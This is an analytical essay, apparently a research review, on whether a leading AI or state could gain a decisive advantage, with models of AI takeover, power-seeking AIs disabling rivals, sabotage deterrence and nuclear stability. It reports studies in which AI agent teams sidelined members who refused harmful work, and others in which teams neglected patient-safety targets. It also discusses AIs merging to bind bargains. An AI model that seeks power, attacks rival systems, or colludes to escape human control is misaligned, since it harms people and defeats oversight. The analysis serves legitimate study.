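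A shortage of chips doesn't necessarily help the follower. If the leader earns more from its AI and spends the money on hardware, it can run more copies and earn even more. Sytsma modelled this process with two competing blocs. In the model, better AI leads to wider use, wider use helps developers improve it, and income pays for hardware.

If a lead in AI technology and a lead in its use reinforce each other, the gap can widen even if techniques spread. Suppose diffusion and similar forces alone would shrink each lead by 20 per cent a year. If the two leads start out equal and each also adds 30 per cent of its size to the other every year, both grow by about 10 per cent a year.

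Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with different assumptions, and the gap between leader and follower eventually closed in only about a fifth of them. In some others, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. Of the simulations with that result, 96 per cent included self-reinforcing progress in AI technology, and most of the rest depended on reinvestment in hardware.

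We shouldn't read these shares as probabilities. The simulations drew the parameter for self-reinforcing progress evenly from a range of −0.30 to 0.50, so progress was self-reinforcing from the start in about five-eighths of them. The model also has only two blocs, so weaker rivals can't combine.

### Could a leader emerge from gradual progress?

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that a decisive advantage is possible even if many companies improve gradually, as in Hanson's picture. He wrote that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have defeated the entire world of 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete within about a decade. If AI makes change 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of four months to three years might give as large an advantage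 as those 30 years did.

A company could build an unbeatable lead without inventing more than everyone else combined. Suppose the rest of the world publishes 90 discoveries, the leader keeps 10 of its own secret and its nearest rival keeps 8. The leader can use 100 and the rival 98. If having more discoveries makes further ones easier, the gap will grow. Leaks and spying could narrow it, but Kokotajlo doubted that they would speed up as much as research, because they depend on people. He put the chance that one project could gain a decisive advantage at 30 per cent or more.

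Kokotajlo later realized that in this argument he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If a company is 120 ideas ahead and its rivals find 10 a month, it is a year ahead. If they start finding 100 a month, the same 120 ideas put it little more than five weeks ahead. To remain a year ahead, the company must now be 1,200 ideas ahead, which is difficult if most of its progress comes from discoveries that everyone can use.

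The correction weakens the argument considerably where progress is shared, but less where a few companies keep most of it to themselves. Kokotajlo still thought a decisive advantage was more likely than in earlier periods of rapid change, because spying might not keep pace. The comparison with past wars is weaker, since a country that could sink every ship of an earlier generation would still have had to occupy and govern the world. The American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted four years without leading to domination.

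Kokotajlo thought rivals in a coalition would struggle to combine their AI research because it depended on a few talented people talking face to face. That argument is also dated. As AI systems do more of the research, rivals may be able to pool computers instead, if they trust one another enough.

### Outgrowing rivals without attacking them

A leader that grows fast enough can become unbeatable without taking anything from its rivals. Suppose one country produces 60 per cent of the world's output. If its output rises a hundredfold while everyone else's doubles, its share rises to almost 99 per cent. The other countries would be twice as rich as before, but they could no longer compete with it.

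Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, describes how a small lead in AI might become unbeatable. If AI and robots can do all kinds of work, a country can use its output to build more workers, who then produce even more. Davidson thinks growth would then become faster than exponential, as under the *x*² rule, and the largest economy would pull away. Most economists do not expect AI to accelerate growth that much.

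The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, but if the other countries trade freely among themselves, they form an economy three times as large and will outgrow it. To outgrow the rest of the world, a country or trading bloc must start with more than half of world output, the same threshold that decides the simple game with three states. Forethought considers it possible for a country to reach that share. Britain's share of world output rose about eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a comparable rise could take the American share to about 70 per cent.

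The leader would also have to stop others from copying its technology. That would mean forbidding its companies to make very profitable sales abroad, since much of the world's labour, machinery and raw materials is there. An AI company could earn a fortune by telling German workers how to build advanced robots in German factories, but Germany would then have the robots. Forethought concludes that one country probably could outgrow the rest, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading. A small group that had seized power might make that effort, as might an alliance of democracies acting against authoritarian states.

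A commenter in the *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* discussion on the forum LessWrong thought that secrets would become much easier to keep once AI systems do all the research, because no human employee would know anything worth leaking. This may be right about research inside a data centre, but a customer could still take apart a robot to learn how it works.

Members of a winning bloc would have reason to worry about one another. If 51 of 100 equal partners outgrow the other 49, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Forethought replies that a shared ideology or binding commitments might hold the bloc together, and that a single country could prevent its own regions from breaking away.

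A lead in output might also be temporary, because followers could catch up once the leader reached the limits of technology. The leader could keep its lead by claiming resources that nobody owns yet. The Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's energy, so if the leader controlled the rest, followers could not catch up just by copying its technology.

Forethought thinks a single company is much less likely to outgrow the world, mainly because it would start with so little physical capital. A company with $1 trillion of machines and factories, against about $400 trillion elsewhere, would overtake the rest of the world in nine months if its capital doubled every month. Davidson originally estimated that doubling would take about a year soon after human-level AI, but he later thought a company might have far better technology by the time it began expanding.

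Secure property rights would make being outgrown much less painful. Foreigners who owned 30 per cent of the leading company's shares would receive 30 per cent of its dividends, and the owners of land and minerals could charge more for them. But property rights would not keep the others independent, since owners could sell their mines and factories to the leader one by one until it controlled nearly everything.

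Those rights would also last only as long as the leader was willing to respect them. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine whether the United States could convince other governments that it would not use such an advantage to threaten their survival. They conclude that this would be hard if everyone were certain the advantage was coming, because the gains from breaking a promise could exceed any penalty, and a later government might have different intentions. It would be easier if other governments doubted that the advantage would be decisive or expected it to be temporary. Rivals may therefore have a reason to act early against a country that merely seems likely to outgrow them.

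## Could a leading AI disable its rivals before they arm or combine?

A leading AI could disable its rivals if it could prepare an attack before they had built AIs able to prepare a defence. This would take a much smaller lead than outgrowing them would. The rivals' chances of avoiding this depend on how far behind they are, how quickly they can protect themselves and whether they help one another. States with nuclear weapons are harder to disable than companies or AI systems acting for themselves.

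### A race between attack and defence

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein developed the Lag-Attack-Defence model to work out when one AI would end up alone. In the model, two power-seeking AIs each go through a takeoff, during which they become free to pursue their own goals and able to plan an attack or a defence. The leader then prepares to disable the follower permanently, and the follower prepares to make that impossible.

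Let *T* be the length of a takeoff, *L* the follower's lag, *A* the time needed to prepare and carry out an attack, and *D* the time needed for a defence. If the leader's takeoff begins on day 0, its attack comes on day *T* + *A*. The follower's takeoff begins on day *L*, so its defence is complete on day *L* + *T* + *D*. The leader wins if

*T* + *A* < *L* + *T* + *D*

*T* appears on both sides and cancels out, leaving

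*A* < *L* + *D*

In this model, a two-day takeoff and a two-year takeoff have the same result if the other three quantities stay the same. The condition favours the attacker. A follower that can defend itself exactly as fast as the leader can attack still loses, because it starts later.

Nobody knows the true values, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also treat them as uncertain, with a normal (bell-shaped) distribution for each. They give two examples, with standard deviations in brackets:

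| Lag | Attack time | Defence time | Chance that one AI ends up alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (3) | 6 (1) | 3 (1) | Almost 1 |
| 15 (3) | 30 (3) | 3 (1) | About 0.003 |

The leader's margin is *L* + *D* − *A*. In the first example it averages 60 + 3 − 6 = 57, with a standard deviation of √(3² + 1² + 1²), or about 3.3. The follower survives only if the margin falls below zero, which is 17 standard deviations below the average. In the second example the margin averages −12, with a standard deviation of about 4.4. The leader wins only if the margin is at least 2.75 standard deviations above average, which happens about 0.3 per cent of the time.

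Both results are so extreme partly because the examples assume little uncertainty. If the standard deviation of the attack time in the second example were 15 instead of 3, the leader's chance would rise from 0.3 per cent to about 22 per cent. Anyone making a real forecast would have to be at least that uncertain.

In late 2026 the two best AI companies were roughly level, and many others were several months behind. Under the model, if an attack took a month, the runner-up would have a fair chance and the others would have none.

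### What the model assumes

Takeoff time cancels out only if it is the same for both AIs. If a developer spends an extra month making its system safe, that month adds to its lag. A follower that copies the leader's methods might have a shorter takeoff.

Bostrom argued that the shape of a takeoff matters. Suppose an AI needs nine months to get from human level to the point where it drives most of its own improvement, and three more to become strongly superintelligent. A leader six months ahead becomes strongly superintelligent in month 12, while the follower starts driving most of its own improvement only in month 15. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein answer that this gap has no effect in their model, where an attack's success depends only on timing. They accept that the gap would matter if a more capable attacker were more likely to win. That seems realistic, so the growing gaps that accelerating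 progress can produce probably help the leader.

In the model, the follower also starts its defence only after its own takeoff, but people can protect a data centre long before they have a superintelligence to run in it. If the defence has a head start of *H* days, the leader wins when *A* < *L* + *D* − *H*. In the first example, a head start of more than 57 days would save the follower. Ordinary AI systems that find and repair security flaws could provide some of this protection.

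Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein define an attack as something that disables the victim for good. A real attack might only destroy some equipment or force a rival to restore its AI from a backup. The rival would survive but fall further behind, which would make a second attack easier. A defence that works today may also fail against next year's AI, so the contest might last longer than the single round in the model.

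### Would the leader choose to attack?

An AI that could attack might still decide against it. In a later version of the model, the leader compares the value it places on winning (*W*), on a failed attack (*F*) and on leaving its rival alone (*N*). It attacks if its chance of success is greater than

(*N* − *F*) / (*W* − *F*)

Suppose a leading AI values a successful attack on its rival at 100, leaving the rival alone at 60 and a failed attack at 0. Attacking is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 60 per cent. If a failed attack is worth 50, because the victim can do little in return, the chance need only be above 20 per cent. If a failed attack would leave the leader no worse off than not attacking, any chance of success is enough. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore expect a leader to attack unless it would lose valuable trade or suffer serious retaliation. This conclusion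 depends on the leader valuing total control far more than a shared world. If it valued leaving the rival alone at 95 and a failed attack at 0, it would need to be more than 95 per cent sure of success.

An AI may not know whether it is the leader. If it would have a 90 per cent chance of disabling its rivals as the leader and none as a follower, and it thinks the two positions equally likely, its overall chance is 45 per cent. It also has more reason to defend itself, because a rival may be about to attack.

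More rivals also make an attack less attractive, because the leader must defeat all of them to end up alone. If it has an independent 90 per cent chance of defeating each one, it has a 66 per cent chance of defeating all four rivals, or 59 per cent if there are five. The fifth rival would therefore deter a leader that attacks only when its chance of success is at least 60 per cent. But if the rivals all run the same software, one flaw might expose them all, and the leader's chance could stay near 90 per cent however many there are.

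A commenter on an online draft of the paper asked why the AIs would fight at all, since both sides lose something in a fight and AIs might find a way to bind themselves permanently to a deal. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume they cannot. The follower then has no reason to make concessions, because the leader would still gain by attacking afterwards. If unbreakable agreements are possible, the two might avoid war by forming a permanent union, which would also end their rivalry.

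The same reader expected more realistic models to favour the leader even more, since it could use its information and resources in many ways besides a single attack. A follower would also have more options, such as hiding copies of itself or finding allies.

### Does AI favour attackers or defenders?

The offence-defence balance is the relative ease of attacking and defending at a given level of technology and investment. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued in 2019 that it can shift as both sides invest more, even if they increase their investment equally. In computer security, early investments tend to help attackers and later ones tend to help defenders.

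Suppose a program has 100 flaws. The attacker and the defender search independently, each finds the same share of the flaws, and the defender repairs every flaw it finds.

| Share of flaws each side finds | Flaws the attacker can still use, on average | Chance that it has at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 63% |
| 10% | 9 | Almost 100% |
| 50% | 25 | Almost 100% |
| 90% | 9 | Almost 100% |
| 99% | 1 | 63% |
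| 99.9% | 0.1 | 10% |

The defender becomes fairly safe only when it has found nearly all the flaws, but after that the attacker's greater skill makes little difference. If the defender has found 99.9 per cent of them, even an attacker that knows every flaw has only a 10 per cent chance of finding one it can use. A follower with good enough defences might therefore survive against a much more capable leader, unless the leader discovers kinds of flaw that the follower cannot recognise.

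AI has made this sort of search much easier. In the 2025 final of a contest held by DARPA, the American military's research agency, AI systems found 54 of the 70 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software, and repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. In the simple example, finding 77 per cent of flaws would still leave an attacker plenty to use, but models have improved a great deal since that contest. Attackers can use the same tools, and a repair protects a computer only if somebody installs it.

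General claims about whether cyber offence or defence has the advantage are also unreliable. Rebecca Slayton, whom Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein cite as a sceptic, argued in 2017 that the balance depends on the skills and organisation of the particular attacker and defender. A laboratory that has worked on security for years could be hard to attack even if most companies remain easy targets.

In a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon guesses that AI would favour the defence in land war, because attackers have to cross open ground, where better sensors and targeting expose them. Cyberattacks might also discourage aggression, because a general who suspects that an enemy has tampered with the army's systems will be less confident that a complicated operation will work. But if one side could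 remove every intrusion from its own systems while disabling the other's communications, Fearon thinks it might have a large advantage, at least for a short time.

### Could AI undo nuclear retaliation?

A country that can strike back after a nuclear attack is very hard to conquer. Some worry that AI could take this ability away, either by finding all of a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers or by making a missile defence that lets nothing through. Fearon thinks neither is likely.

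A disarming strike has to destroy almost all of a rival's weapons at once. Suppose a country has 100 nuclear weapons and an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all 100 is only 37 per cent. Even at 99.9 per cent for each weapon, there is nearly a one-in-ten chance that at least one survives. The attacker also cannot rehearse the operation against the real target, so Fearon doubts that an AI could reliably estimate its chance of success. The researcher Edward Geist goes further and argues that combining the data from so many sensors may be too hard for any computer. The defender can use decoys to make the task harder still.

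Missile defence has similar problems. An attacker can use missiles that change course unpredictably, add decoys or build more missiles. It can also use weapons that don't fly. Russia seems to have developed its nuclear-powered torpedo partly out of concern about American missile defences. If AI made the oceans transparent, countries could move their missile submarines to large lakes, such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, where enemy submarine hunters could not follow.

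Fearon uses North Korea to show how much protection nuclear weapons give. North Korea has about 7 per cent of the United States' population and a tiny economy, yet the United States cannot safely invade it. Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side may win because it cares more about the outcome. On this view, even a country that had outgrown the rest of the world could not easily take over a nuclear-armed one.

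These countermeasures take time, which weakens the argument if AI progress is very fast. A navy cannot move its submarines or build a new kind of weapon in a month. Fearon acknowledges that an AI that could control leaders' minds would defeat his reasoning, but he considers such powers too speculative to plan around. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. They compare people speculating about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas trying to imagine how humans might defeat them.

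Fearon's case is stronger against a leader a few months ahead of its rivals than against one that has had years to use a superintelligence. His case also does not require every countermeasure to work. IAPS distinguishes a decisive strategic advantage, which would almost certainly let a country get its way, from an "overwhelming" one, which would let it do so with negligible losses. A country with only a decisive advantage might well decide not to fight if it expected to lose two cities while winning.

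Nuclear deterrence protects AI companies and AI systems much less than it protects states. A company has no nuclear weapons, and its government is unlikely to start a nuclear war because someone has corrupted the company's latest model. A leading AI might therefore disable every rival AI without provoking nuclear retaliation. Deterrence also assumes that the attacker has something to lose. A threat to destroy cities would restrain an AI acting for itself only if it needed the people, power stations or computers in them.

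Rendall and colleagues warn that a government might be quicker to use its nuclear weapons in a crisis if it wrongly believed they were vulnerable. AI could therefore make nuclear war more likely without making it winnable.

### Would rivals combine in time?

A leader that can beat any one rival may lose to several together. Millidge supports this with an analogy to strategy games such as *Civilization*. Against computer-controlled opponents, a player who gets ahead usually keeps growing until nobody can compete. When several people play, they expect this and ally against the strongest player. In Millidge's experience, these multiplayer games often settle into two large alliances of nearly equal strength.

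Millidge thinks AIs would be more like these players than like the rulers of early empires, whose messages could take months to arrive and who often wanted things other than relative power. AIs could exchange proposals in seconds and calculate what would happen if the leader kept growing. The same abilities might have saved some of the states that Qin conquered one at a time.

Strategy games make it easier to balance against a leader than it may be among real AI systems, though, because players usually start with equal resources and can see roughly who is ahead, and the rules keep one early success from ending the game. Better calculation also does not remove the temptation to leave the fighting to others, since an AI that correctly predicts its neighbours will stop the leader without its help has a good reason to stay out.

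Speed is a greater difficulty. Suppose the leader has 40 units of power and doubles it every month, while its rivals have 60 in total and double theirs every two months. The leader overtakes all of them combined after about five weeks. If the doubling times were one year and two years, overtaking them would take 14 months. AIs might agree on an alliance within five weeks, but humans would have to approve it for as long as they remained in charge, and companies and governments would probably still be discussing it.

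The rivals also have to know whom to oppose. Developers can keep their best models secret for months, which is harder to do with an army on the border. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think this uncertainty protects rivals, because an AI that is unsure of its position is less likely to attack. But it also makes a coalition harder to form. If five AIs each suspect the other four, they may all build defences and never combine against the one that is ahead.

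The leader can also buy off some of its rivals, as Qin did. If one rival in the example has 15 units, its support would give the leader 55 against the remaining 45. A state offers land or money for such support, but an AI developer can offer a copy of a better model, which it can deliver immediately and still keep. A rival that expected to be disabled after the others would be foolish to accept, but it might do so anyway if refusing meant being disabled first.

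Software makes some kinds of cooperation easier too. Suppose an attack takes 40 days to prepare and a defence takes 10, and three followers are 20, 60 and 90 days behind the leader. If each works alone, only the nearest has a defence in time, on day 30. If it immediately shares that defence with the other two, all three are safe. It gives up little by sharing, and it keeps the leader from taking the other two's resources. A shared defence seems more realistic than a joint attack on the leader, because nobody has to risk going first.

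### Sabotage as a form of balancing

States might act against a leading AI project before it produces anything able to attack them. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that they would, and called the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If a country seemed close to a superintelligence that would let it dominate the others, its rivals would threaten to sabotage the project, perhaps by cyberattack at first and by military force in the extreme case. Knowing this, no country would try to get far ahead.

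Sabotage has the same purpose as balancing, but it works by holding the leader back, which neither an arms build-up nor an alliance does directly. One determined state could do it alone, so it partly avoids the free-riding problem. If the saboteur is eight months behind and sets the leader back six months, the gap shrinks to two months.

The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, in which each side can destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) stress in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that under MAIM, a state would act to stop a project it considered an imminent threat, without waiting for an attack. They propose that states agree on inspections, discuss what they would not tolerate, and begin with mild forms of sabotage. Their clearest red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which AIs design their successors without human help.

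Critics have disputed several steps of this reasoning. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that one country would get far enough ahead, since the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion, in which AI systems speed up AI research, could turn those months into an enormous gap. Whether it would depends on the returns to AI research, which remain uncertain.

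David Abecassis, in MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, notes that deterrence needs a red line, a stage of AI progress that rivals can detect and interrupt in time. If recursive self-improvement takes only days or weeks, it comes too late to serve as that red line. Hendrycks and Khoja think it would more likely take months or years, and that inspections would let states set earlier limits if necessary.

Detecting the danger is hard even when progress is slow, which is the main argument of *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, by Jason Ross Arnold in AI Frontiers. Outsiders can see large data centres and estimate how many chips they hold, but Miles Brundage, in the Perry World House volume, thinks outward signs alone probably cannot reveal what the chips are doing. A state might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence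 would have this problem, with or without MAIM. That is a fair defence against the charge that MAIM causes the instability, but it does not help states direct their threats at the right projects.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND raised a different objection. A country that gives up its project under threat loses just what it would lose to sabotage, so it may as well continue and hope to escape. This is good reason to doubt that threats alone would deter anyone. But sabotage can still stop a country that ignores the threat, so the balance would survive if states could keep disrupting such projects and were willing to risk war.

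Delaney's analysis for IAPS breaks the argument into three steps, with the United States in the lead. Delaney gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect a lone American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, there is a 60 per cent chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage. If that happens, there is a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three is therefore about 25 per cent. These estimates are one researcher's judgments. The first two steps alone imply a 42 per cent chance of a delay of at least six months, and there is a substantial chance, about 17 per cent, that China would cause such a delay and the United States would not back down.

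China might also prefer to let the United States do the expensive work and follow closely behind, as Karl Mueller suggests in the Perry World House volume. IAPS adds that Russia may have more reason than China to use sabotage, because Russia has little chance of catching up.

Even if MAIM preserves the balance between states, it could make the balance between AI systems more fragile. It works only while AI projects remain vulnerable, and Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid protecting them in ways that rivals would see as a serious escalation. IAPS likewise notes that someone who favours MAIM might oppose the highest level of cybersecurity. But in the Lag-Attack-Defence model, strong defences save the followers. Data centres that foreign governments can easily disrupt may also be easy targets for a leading AI.

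### Can a leader calm its rivals?

Patell and Guest doubt that promises alone would reassure a rival, and they compare several ways the United States could make its restraint believable. To do so, it would have to do something that a country planning to dominate the world would not do.

A leading country could not show its rivals that it is peaceful simply by spending money. Suppose avoiding a preventive war is worth 200 to any leading country, and dominating the others later is worth another 1,000 to an aggressive one. A peaceful country would pay 100 to reassure its rivals, but an aggressive country would too, because it has even more to gain from being left alone.

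With a better signal, the country would lose something only if it broke its word. It could stake its reputation, but a country that had become all-powerful might no longer care what others thought. Patell and Guest see more promise in a deposit that the United States would forfeit if it attacked. In the example, the deposit would have to be worth more than 1,000, and someone would have to keep it where even a superintelligence could not take it back.

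Another possibility is to build AI systems that refuse to help overthrow foreign governments. Developers cannot yet make an AI refuse reliably, and foreign inspectors would have to confirm both that the known systems would refuse and that no secret systems existed. The systems would also have to pass the restriction on to every successor they helped to design. Even then, an AI that refused to plan an attack might still invent a technology that somebody else could use for one.

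A government may also become more ambitious as its power grows. Regular diplomacy would help rivals notice this change, though perhaps too late to respond.

The United States may not need to remove all doubt about its intentions, however. A rival that fears nuclear war and is unsure the American advantage would be decisive might need only a modest increase in trust to choose peace. But a rival that feels safe also has less reason to arm, find allies or interfere with the leading project. As Walt's theory implies for states, a leader that seems friendly may meet little resistance until it is too strong to stop.

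## Could AI systems outgrow the limits of empires, or unite by agreement?

An organisation run by copies of one AI could probably grow much larger than any company or empire before its centre lost control, because copies with the same goals would have little reason to cheat one another. It would still have limits, since teams of identical AI agents already withhold information and overlook problems that a single agent would fix. Rival AIs might also end their rivalry by building a joint successor, but each would need to know the successor's goals, and nobody can yet establish what an advanced AI's goals are.

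### Why companies stop growing

Markets can coordinate production through prices, but the economist Ronald Coase (1937) argued in *The Nature of the Firm* that companies exist because markets are costly to use, since buyers have to discover prices and negotiate a contract for each exchange. An employer can replace many of these contracts with one, in which a worker agrees to follow instructions within certain limits. But directing people also has costs, which rise as a company grows. Williamson (1988), in *The Logic of Economic Organization*, restates Coase's conclusion that a company reaches its limit when organising one more transaction itself costs as much as leaving it to the market.

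Oliver Williamson argued in 1967 that loss of control is the main limit on a company's size. In his model, each subordinate carries out only a fraction, *a*, of what a superior intends. The losses compound from layer to layer, so with *k* layers below the top, *a*ᵏ of the original intent reaches the bottom (explained in van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015, *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*).

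| Share of intent that each layer passes on | Share that arrives after seven layers | Labour needed for one unit of intended work |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 48% | 2.09 |
| 99% | 93% | 1.07 |
| 99.9% | 99.3% | 1.01 |

If every manager directs ten people, seven layers are enough to reach ten million workers. Suppose that combining many small companies into one of this size cuts the labour needed for each task by 30 per cent. If each layer passes on 90 per cent of the intent, the losses multiply the labour needed by 2.09. Even after the 30 per cent saving, the giant company needs about 1.5 times as much labour as companies small enough to lose nothing, so they will undercut it. If each layer passes on 99 per cent, the giant company needs only three-quarters as much labour as the small companies and will undercut them.

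Selfish or lazy subordinates make the losses worse, but Williamson thought control would weaken even if everyone had the same objectives, because people distort messages as they pass them on. In an experiment by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, eighteen people redrew a picture of an owl, each copying the previous person's drawing, and the last drawing was recognisably a cat. A chief executive who takes on more divisions also has less attention for each.

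Real companies lose less control over some things than others. *Transmission control through organizational hierarchy* used questionnaires from 215 departments and found that control over results passed through three levels of management with relatively little loss, while control over how people behaved hardly carried from one level to the next. The limit on company size can also rise. Canbäck's *Bureaucratic Limits of Firm Size*, based on research completed in 2002, reported that no American business had more than a million employees or ten levels of management. Walmart has since passed two million employees.

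### Would copies of one AI do better?

The computer engineer Wei Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would remove most of these limits, which Dai blamed mainly on differences in values. Managers protect their careers, workers shirk, departments hide bad news, and companies spend money monitoring them all. If every worker were a copy of one AI, loyal to the same person, the copies could ask each other for information and expect honest answers. Dai saw no reason, on efficiency grounds alone, why copies of one AI should not run an entire economy. A country that allowed this could outcompete those that refused.

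Part of the gain from merging would come from setting prices jointly. Suppose one monopolist makes a chip, another needs one for each unit of its product, and neither has other costs. The number of units customers buy is 12 minus the price. The chipmaker does best by charging 6, the manufacturer then charges 9, and together they earn 27. A single company would charge customers 6 and earn 36. Human companies can merge for this reason too, but the cost of running a larger organisation may use up the gain.

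Bostrom had made a similar argument in *Superintelligence*, and added that an AI with perfectly loyal parts would find it easier to keep its techniques secret from rivals.

Millidge thinks communication would also improve. People exchange roughly a word a second, while AIs might send each other their internal states at terabytes a second. The centre could also give every copy the same exact instruction at once, which would remove most of the loss that Williamson expected as instructions pass down a hierarchy. Reports sent up to the centre would be harder to handle. If a million copies each write 1,000 words a day, the centre receives a billion words a day, and something has to decide which of them matter. More copies could do the reading, but they would then form a layer of managers.

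The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that central planners cannot gather all the knowledge people have about their own circumstances, much of which goes out of date quickly. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah raised a related objection in a discussion with Dai. In his experience, large companies had trouble less because employees were disloyal than because the company's plan was too large and complicated for any of them to understand. Dai replied that an AI could be at least as efficient as a group of independent companies if it ran each division as a separate business and stepped in only when coordination would clearly help.

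Shah answered that such divisions would no longer compete with outsiders. If one division is the only supplier of steel, it may be wasteful for years because there is no cheaper supplier to compare it with. But Shah thought this effect was probably small and came to agree that conflicts of interest are the larger problem. Dai remained a little unsure, partly because Robin Hanson had written that people with identical values may still coordinate badly. Dai also acknowledged that many Western intellectuals had once wrongly expected Soviet central planning to outperform markets.

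Rivals that grow at the same rate keep their shares, so removing the limits on size would not necessarily leave one winner. Dai's argument leads to a single power only if the larger organisation is also more efficient and nobody stops it. Shah expected laws against monopoly to keep restraining companies, and worried more about a government that put its whole economy under one AI and no longer had to answer to its citizens.

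### Experiments with teams of identical agents

Researchers have begun to test whether copies of one model work together as smoothly as Dai expected. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, gave ten copies of the same model different pieces of information and told them to maximise the group's total revenue. The copies lost nothing by sharing information. Copies of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 79 per cent as many tasks as perfect cooperation would have allowed, but copies of OpenAI's o3 completed only 17 per cent. When software shared the information automatically, the o3 copies reached 95 per cent, so most of their shortfall came from failing to help one another.

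The game used 2025 models and credited each copy with its own revenue, which may have encouraged rivalry. A small payment for sharing improved cooperation. The result still counts against Dai's argument, because copies with identical weights and instructions did not reliably act on their common goal.

Copies could drift further apart if they learned from their work. After five years, an AI running a port might have different priorities from one running a hospital. The centre could replace either with a fresh copy, which no emperor could do with a governor, but it would lose what the old copy had learned.

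Copies that stay alike have the opposite weakness, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measured how many independent opinions a team really provides. If *N* agents have an average correlation of *ρ* between their answers, they are worth

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

independent agents. With a correlation of 0.85, thirty agents are worth about 1.2, and adding more hardly helps. In one test of difficult multiple-choice questions, thirty copies that debated with each other produced no more variety of answers than one. Teams that mixed different models did better. Most of the models were small, but the formula applies to any organisation whose members think alike. A rival with a different AI might notice an error that a million loyal copies had all missed.

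Larger teams of AI agents also run into ordinary coordination problems. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), adding agents made results worse on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than 45 per cent of the time. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that output per agent rose at first as the team grew, then fell as communication took up more of the work. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) found that agents made conflicting changes and waited for slower teammates.

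A team can also act less responsibly than its members would alone. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of the same model on twelve tasks, ten of which involved writing business proposals. The teams did better on business goals and worse on ethics. When some agents refused to work on a harmful proposal, the others stopped emailing them and finished it without them.

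To find out why this happens, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (*Aligning AI Teams*, 2026) had a team of agents build a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The team had a manager and eight programmers, all copies of one Claude model. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. It could not meet both targets, so the agents had to choose between safety and lower costs.

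With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the teams' programs caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than a single agent's programs did, by 59 percentage points. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and five points or less for the two weakest. But the gap did not always grow with capability. When the task was to recommend popular news articles while avoiding misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points.

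On the sepsis task, the main cause was diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. The programmers concentrated on their own parts. Teams tested the finished program less often than single agents did, and were less likely to fix any harm they found. Once Srinivasan and colleagues accounted for this behaviour, the single agent's average advantage shrank from 24 points to 4. The link was weaker on the news task.

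Group chats and peer review among the agents did not reliably help. The best remedy was to put one agent in charge of the safety of the whole program, with authority to change anyone's code, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements. This closed most or all of the gap for nearly every model on both tasks.

The agents had no conflicting aims, so these findings support Williamson's view that a large organisation can depart from its leader's intentions even when everyone in it is loyal. They are much weaker evidence of how large an AI organisation could become. Nine agents are a poor guide to how nine million would behave, the remedy took little effort, and the teams that Shen and colleagues studied achieved more for their clients than single agents did. An AI organisation might therefore outgrow its rivals while doing harm that none of its copies would have chosen alone.

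### Why rivals cannot trust a bargain

Two rivals may fight even when both would prefer a settlement. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) analyses one reason, the commitment problem. Both rivals would gain from a lasting bargain, but one will later have reason to break it, and nobody can force it to comply.

Suppose two AIs, A and B, are competing for 100 units of resources. In a war, the winner takes everything and each side uses up 10 units fighting. If A has a 60 per cent chance of winning, A can expect 50 units from war on average and B can expect 30. Dividing the resources 60–40 without fighting would leave each of them 10 units better off.

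Now suppose A is growing faster and will have a 90 per cent chance of winning next year. A could then expect 80 units from war, so it would no longer accept 60, and B would be left with 20 at most. Since B can expect 30 by fighting today, it attacks, although both would have preferred a lasting 60–40 division.

### Building a joint successor

Dai had proposed a way around this problem in *trade or merge?*, a 2008 message to an online mailing list. Two AIs, A and B, would build a third that pursues a weighted average of their goals, then transfer all their information and physical assets to it. In the example, the new AI would devote 60 units to A's goals and 40 to B's. A could not demand more the next year because it would no longer exist.

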